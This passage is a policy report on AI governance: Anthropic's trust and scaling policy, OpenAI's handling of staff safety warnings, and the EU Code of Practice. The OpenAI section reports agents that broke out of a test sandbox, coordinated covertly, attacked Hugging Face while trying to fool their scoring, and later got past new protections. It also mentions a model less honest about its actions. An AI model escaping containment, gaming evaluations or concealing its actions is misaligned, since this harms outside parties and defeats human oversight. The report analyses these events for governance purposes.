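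Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contained the draft prospectus. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 per cent of the general shareholder vote, between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote | No |
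| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of that vote, so they can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose the 50.1 per cent once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, they keep it even if they sell or give away nearly all their other stock. Each founder also held about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

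This arrangement partly answers an objection from Harvard Law that outside investors could block the company's mission, which *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported in June, before the prospectus was public. Outside investors now lose any general vote in which the founders vote together, so the founders are the more important group to watch.

It is harder to establish who can change or abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier essay, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or rewrite it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. loops found that under the charter in force before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the consent of both the trust and large majorities of several share classes. Any provision for bypassing the trustees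 would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people who run Anthropic need only their own staff's support to override the body meant to check them. Stokel-Walker emphasises that any change would be hard because several parties would have to agree. Both can be right, because the need for agreement protects the trust in a passing quarrel but protects it less in a crisis that unites the founders and staff against the trustees.

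### From a test result to the boardroom

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of its daily implementation. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also handles reports of breaches and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

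The officer helps make decisions under the policy and then oversees compliance with it, two jobs that the three lines model keeps separate.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Specialists draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. Directors who read these documents would see objections in the critics' own words, whereas the managers of Columbia's last flight got a three-minute summary. However, the directors would see the objections only after the executives had decided.

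The one exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

Version 3.2 gave the trust more access to information in April 2026. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete copy of the report and may publish criticism of the company, but not confidential details. Unless the trustees demand a review, one is required only when Anthropic withholds important information from a report on a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic describes the whole practice as an experiment.

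Staff may also act as a check, because at least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get it, but Anthropic narrowed the group as the company grew, citing the sensitivity of some material. Directors also receive a quarterly update on suspected breaches of the policy, including those an investigation did not confirm.

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. SaferAI had marked the company down for not having one. The committee's members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. But the governance rules in version 3.4 of the policy do not mention the committee, so the policy gives it no right to see test results before a release.

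### What version 3 gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with two lists: measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

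Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is likely in a race. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause in any circumstances, but this leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

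Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective problem. It argued that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone, citing research from RAND, an American think tank, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

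Testing was also less decisive than Anthropic had assumed in its original policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use them to show that the danger was low, though the results did not establish that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such trials finished. Anthropic said it had taken precautions in such cases, but that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act.

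These are serious reasons, and a promise that a company expects to break protects nobody. Anthropic considered keeping the old wording and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always pass, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

The timing is less reassuring, because on 10 February, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that the model had not, but said such assessments were more subjective than it would like. The company gave up its firmest promise as its models approached the higher thresholds. OpenAI's partial pause in August showed that a developer could stop some work on its own, but the pause lasted two weeks, which is a poor test of whether it could sustain a long one.

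The new approach shares a weakness with Google DeepMind's, since any company can point to a careless rival as a reason to continue. Anthropic does more to limit this by requiring itself to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, explain the comparison with competitors, and get approval from the board and the trust. Even so, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow frontier development unilaterally, and thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

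Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust. The company's published explanation of version 3 mentions neither the directors' vote nor the trustees' advice. The trustees may have objected, or they may have thought the old promise unworkable. Two months later they gained new powers over outside review, perhaps because they asked for them. The public record shows neither their view of the change nor the reason for the new powers.

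### Three disputes

Suppose first that the trust's directors want to replace Dario Amodei. Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, so four votes out of seven would be enough. The founders can't remove those four directors through the general vote, and the trustees could replace any of the four who hesitated. The trust should therefore be able to replace Amodei if its seats are full and its directors agree. If one of its seats were empty, the vote could tie three to three, and Amodei would stay.

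Winning that vote might not settle the matter, because the founders could keep Amodei on the board in one of the three seats they control. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also try to overrule the trust with the employees' support. Anthropic's staff might then be able to help reverse a dismissal by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's in 2023 by threatening to leave.

The trust's directors would be in a stronger position in a dispute over the safety policy. If management proposed weaker rules, four directors could reject them, and the founders' votes as shareholders would not count. The trustees have only a right to be consulted, so they would have to act through the directors they chose. Strengthening the policy against management's wishes would be harder because, under the rules, changes come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board could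 presumably order them to draft a stronger policy, but it would depend on reluctant executives to write and implement it.

The trust is weakest when the dispute is about releasing a model. In the earlier example, a model scored 52 per cent on the official hacking test and 63 per cent with better tools. Such a gap could arise at Anthropic, which found in a review of its first year under the policy that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the lower score, the policy would not normally require them to ask the board or the trust before releasing the model. If they disagreed, the policy does not specify whose view prevails, and the officer would be resisting the head of the company.

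The directors have general authority over management and could halt a release if they heard about it in time. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for the company to defer to the board on releases. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to stop a release.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives it a narrower power than that suggests. The trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, but the executives who write the report are also the first to judge how heavily it relies on them. Anthropic's pre-listing charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of a few major actions, such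 as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors but does not let them veto the action.

### Disinterested people with an untested power

The trust's supporters can point out that a founder with billions of dollars in shares gains when a successful model comes out on time, while a trustee without shares does not. The trustees can choose directors without asking investors, and issuing more stock does not dilute their power. They are also more clearly separate from Anthropic's board than the directors of OpenAI's foundation are from the board of OpenAI's company. If Anthropic's directors neglected safety for a year, the trustees could replace a majority of them without having to remove themselves.

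The structure would also help Anthropic resist a hostile buyer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer merely because they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh such concerns, and the trust would have chosen most of Anthropic's directors.

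There is no public example of the trustees or the directors they appointed overruling Anthropic's management. Appointing Narasimhan, a respected executive whom Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed, did not require a confrontation with management. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose their successors, so the founders' preferences may last long after their formal role has ended. Frazier called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission, but it also raises doubts about the trustees' independence.

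Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds fit this view. They have worked in public health, national security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They can hire advisers or ask for an outside review, but they may struggle to notice on their own that a technical summary has left out the important test. The trust is therefore better suited to replacing a poor board over several months than to stopping a dangerous release within days.

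### What the prospectus tells investors

Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as saying that holders of Class A shares, the class offered to the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose, so they have notice that it may sometimes choose safety over profit. It tells them much less about when it would do so. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

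Anthropic also tells investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status KSL traces to the trust's power over the board. This status exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, and the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust was meant to provide independent oversight of management, but its power over the board has allowed a senior manager to help choose board candidates. The trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, although the committee has no stated right to refuse.

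Commercial pressure can influence the board even without shareholder votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with roughly $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September. The company estimated net proceeds of about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private share sale, so it could cover the first year's payments even if a major release were delayed. Later payments depend more on revenue from models it has yet to release. Several suppliers also hold non-voting shares and have contracts that set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to influence the company.

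## Staff warnings at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

A board or trust can stop a dangerous release only if somebody tells it about the danger, and that person usually works several levels below the directors. Staff at OpenAI have raised safety and security concerns since before the company released ChatGPT. Enough has become public to trace some of these concerns from the person who raised them to the person who answered.

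### Why safety staff left in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and he accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's area of research. The company dissolved the team the week Leike left.

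Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence but not ready for what would follow. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left that October and also cited limits on publishing as one reason.

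People who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, so these accounts may not represent the whole staff. But Kokotajlo and Brundage had different jobs and complained of the same restriction, which makes a personal grievance a less likely explanation.

### Equity in exchange for silence

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and to keep that promise secret. The exit documents allowed OpenAI to cancel equity that employees had already earned if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. Equity made up much of their pay, and some had only seven days to decide. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose a stake worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

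Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision that allowed it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI this power. The signature means that no one at the top of the company stopped a term that discouraged warnings, though it doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, confirmed that they would keep their equity, and dropped the terms from its exit papers.

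OpenAI may never have used this power, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. It also meant that outsiders could not tell whether former staff who left without complaint were content or were protecting their savings.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Some American states later addressed this gap.

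The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies to make four commitments. They would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed.

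OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. Altman still sat on that committee, so any complaint it received about his priorities would also have gone to him.

The signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few specifics, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out. They blamed confidentiality agreements, which was a reasonable excuse, but outsiders still could not judge whether the concerns were sound. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI for some of the missing facts. OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and the senators asked whether OpenAI did the same and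 to whom its own channels reported. The reporting line matters because a hotline that goes only to management is a poor way to inform directors of management's mistakes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and technical secrets from foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. In the blog post *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's claim that the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially for sharing sensitive information with outside researchers. He says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

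### The signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI was testing how well these agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

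OpenAI asked two non-profit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

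OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report on 26 August, disclosing that in late May an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, found the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and security staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back online the next day.

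OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed part of the failure to how staff passed on warnings. The leaders who handled the July outage and decided whether to restart the tests did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the message board about six weeks earlier, and the staff on call had identified it eight days earlier.

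Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data, and found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", where the technical report used the weaker "could have".

OpenAI was unusually open with its outside investigators. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI limited their study to events between 7 and 13 July. The decisions of late May, 27 June and 5 July came earlier, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why the early warnings had so little effect. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them.

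### The e-mails to executives

OpenAI said the warnings failed because they did not reach the right people. But a month later, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) described a warning that had reached top executives. Two employees had e-mailed them months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Reporters had seen the messages. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that nobody added any safeguards, according to Business Standard (2026), which republished the opening of the article.

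A large part of the problem was that OpenAI already had a system that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved the system after studying the attack. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The two employees seem to have been asking for something similar, but OpenAI's blog post on the incident did not mention their e-mails.

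More monitoring alone might not have been enough, because staff let the test continue after a monitor raised an alarm on 27 June. An alert that quoted the agents' plans would have been harder to misread than one about network traffic, but somebody would still have had to stop a test that managers wanted to finish.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a longer Chinese summary of the newspaper's article, includes OpenAI's reply to the newspaper. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that OpenAI was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for safety concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some development and was strengthening protection around research and testing. As summarised, the reply did not address what the executives had told the two employees.

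Two employees also said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that OpenAI either ignored the concerns or acted very slowly. Outside researchers described similar treatment. Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that it had found a way to read employees' internal conversations. OpenAI at first objected to how Hacktron had tested its systems, but later apologised and paid the researchers $6,500. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at a security non-profit, sent a report through OpenAI's official programme for software flaws and heard nothing for a long time. The report reached the right engineers only after he contacted people he knew at the company.

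AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage.

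### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI promised rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules would apply whether an employee or an automated monitor spotted the problem. OpenAI also set up its monitors to page researchers and security staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

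The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these changes for a worried employee. Under it, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The same reversal might have helped the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing. But the rule covers only severe alerts from monitors, so it would not have forced an executive to act on the two employees' e-mails.

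In September, OpenAI acknowledged that a newer model had got past the new technical protections and reached the internet. It also acknowledged that a search of its records had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed.

### Where the warnings stopped

The evidence for these episodes varies in strength.

| Warning | Who received it | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | The board | A formal warning and later dismissal | His account; OpenAI disputes why it dismissed him |
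| Security complaints from before late 2022 onwards | Top leaders and the board | Some staff concluded that competition came first | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| E-mails about monitoring, months before July 2026 | Top executives | An answer about release dates, and no new safeguards | Messages seen by The New York Times; the employees' word that nothing changed |
| Agents' misconduct in late May 2026 | An internal team | Leaders of the July response did not know | OpenAI |
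| Alarm on 27 June 2026 | Staff on call | The test continued | OpenAI |

OpenAI had operated a hotline for employees' concerns since 2024, and the two employees could also write directly to executives. Nobody has shown that anyone used the hotline for these warnings, and staff may have preferred to go to people they knew, as Boeing's staff did. It was less clear where employees should report misbehaving agents. OpenAI's decision to write rules on who must be told suggests that the team in May had no obvious place to report what it had seen.

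The employees' e-mails reached people who had the power to act but also a reason not to, because better monitoring could have delayed a launch. The reply was about launch dates. Under the three lines model, someone who was not responsible for the release date would have assessed the employees' concern and told the board about any disagreement. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thought the pressure came from competition and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

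The decision in June may have had a more innocent cause. The on-call staff saw hacking during a hacking test, which is easy to dismiss as part of the test. NASA's managers similarly treated falling foam as routine, but they had years to get used to it, while OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving in this way for only weeks. No public evidence shows that anyone pressed the on-call staff to keep the test running.

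If the unnamed sources are right, the older security complaints reached OpenAI's directors, so its board was better informed than Boeing's had been before the 737 MAX crashes. Whether the board heard about the 2026 warnings is unknown. In its technical report, OpenAI described the Safety and Security Committee's oversight and said that its repairs had gone through the usual governance review, but it did not say when the committee first learned of the trouble. OpenAI could give the committee a copy of every serious safety complaint together with management's reply, which would take very little work.

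### A release stopped and three researchers dismissed

In September 2026, researchers' concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the planned launch was days or weeks away, and that the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

But these researchers had test results, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly backed the decision. The two employees had written about a weakness before it caused visible harm and before the company came under outside pressure.

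Three days after that decision became public, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers denied wrongdoing. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate the attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

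OpenAI published no details that would let outsiders decide who was right in the dispute. OpenAI does have to protect secrets. Five days after the researchers' letter, prosecutors announced charges against an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But as with Aschenbrenner, the stated offence in the dispute was sharing information improperly, and the dispute involved contact with outside researchers. If staff can't tell which conversations with an approved investigator are safe, they have reason to say less.

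The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, that fear could deter future warnings. The committee could reduce the fear by reviewing the evidence independently of management and publishing whether the dismissals were justified, without revealing the secrets involved.

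### Growth, scarce resources or culture

OpenAI's rapid growth is another possible explanation. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thought its defences were about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown enormously in four years and was more focused on beating competitors than on strengthening its infrastructure. On this view, monitoring and emergency procedures had not kept up with the models. The agents' behaviour was also new, so even a well-run company might have misread it in May.

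Similar incidents elsewhere support this explanation. Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, and Google made a similar disclosure. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions. A problem this common can't be due mainly to one company's culture. According to 杨's summary, OpenAI had the most such incidents, but the count also depends on how many tests a company runs, how closely it looks for incidents and how much it discloses.

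A shortage of engineers or computing power explains the executives' answer to the e-mails less well. They reportedly cited the release schedule instead, and the monitoring system already existed. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. If that is right, the company had enough people once its leaders decided that security was urgent. Leike's 2024 complaint about computing power was also about how a fast-growing company divided what it had.

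Culture is therefore a good explanation for how executives handled the e-mails, though the evidence for it rests partly on the word of two employees. It is a weaker explanation for the missed signals in May and June, which unclear rules and unfamiliar behaviour explain at least as well. A firmer judgement would require knowing whether staff at Anthropic, Google and Meta had warned their own executives before similar incidents, and what answer they received. It would also require evidence of warnings that OpenAI handled properly, which rarely make the news. Legal investigations may yet reveal some of this evidence. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

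## The EU Code of Practice: responsibility and culture as written duties

The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring had to rely on the executives' goodwill for an answer. In the European Union, a regulator may now ask what happened to such a warning. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level from the board down, and to "promote a healthy risk culture".

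### How the Code relates to the law

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers specific to models at that level. The Act leaves most of the method open, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides one. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

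Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance that should also reduce signatories' paperwork. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they obey the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

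The drafters assumed that the safety duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

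Meta declined to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's list of signatories either. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

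The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct a problem or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Four jobs and the means to do them

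Commitment 8 of the Code deals with responsibility. Its first part, Measure 8.1, closely follows the three lines model, with the board above the three lines. A company can meet the measure in its own way, but it is presumed to comply if it adopts the following arrangement.

A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates, and pass parts of that responsibility to the managers of particular projects. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This executive must not also run research or products. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar position tells the board whether the controls are adequate, with help from an internal audit unit "or equivalent" and from outsiders "as appropriate".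 Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single director.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee would probably both satisfy the Code's provision on oversight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who both approves releases and oversees compliance, is harder to judge. The Code bars the executive in charge of monitoring from running research or product development, but does not clearly bar that person from approving a release. Internal audit may be the largest change for the industry, because seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored did not mention it.

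The committee oversees the company's "processes and measures", which need not include each decision to release a model. Measure 8.1 doesn't require that the committee be able to stop a release or that any of its members understand the tests. Boeing's board would have failed the measure's oversight requirement before the 737 MAX crashes, when no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, but would have met it by the time of the door plug accident.

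Measure 8.2 requires directors and senior executives to check whether the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no amounts. Including computing power is useful because an inspector could compare usage logs with a promise like the one OpenAI made about its superalignment research. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so a company would have to account for a safety budget it announced and never spent.

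### Seven signs of a healthy culture

Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of signs that a company is doing so. The examples are joined by "and/or", so a company need not show all of them, and none sets a numerical target.

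The Code does not specify what would count as proof. In the table below, the second column suggests evidence a company could offer, and the third suggests how that evidence could mislead an inspector.

| Sign in the Code | Evidence a company could show | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff | Records of briefings, and of a launch that leaders delayed for safety | Give scripted speeches, or delay a launch that was late anyway |
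| Staff can discuss and challenge risk decisions | Minutes with objections, written answers and decisions that changed | Record minor objections and keep serious ones to conversation |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk and biased assessments | Pay rules, reporting lines, and promotions of people who recommended delay | Remove launch targets from bonuses while paying assessors mostly in shares |
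| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Exact questions, response rates and results for each team over several years | Ask leading questions, or publish an average that hides an unhappy safety team |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Number of reports, time taken to answer, and the repairs that followed | Encourage trivial reports, or close cases without fixing anything |
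| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The published policy and the yearly notices | Send a notice that nobody reads about a channel that nobody trusts |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Later pay, ratings and careers of people who reported, checked by an outsider | Dismiss them for another stated offence, or wait and give them poor ratings |

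Comparing several signs of a company's safety culture makes deception easier to catch. If a survey finds that almost everyone is comfortable raising concerns, but the reporting channel has no reports and the last three people who used it have left the company, the survey deserves little weight. The FAA's panel did this at Boeing by checking the company's documents and surveys against interviews with staff.

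The promise about retaliation protects people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. It does not clearly cover an employee who warns the board, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI, or one who talks to an outside research organisation such as METR. EU whistleblower law applies separately, but the drafters thought its protection had gaps and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has since opened one.

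The public will see much less of this evidence than the regulator will. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks, but publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, calls this a "baseline" step. AIWI cautions that its transparency ratings don't measure the quality of a company's reporting system or its record of retaliation.

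### What bank supervisors tried

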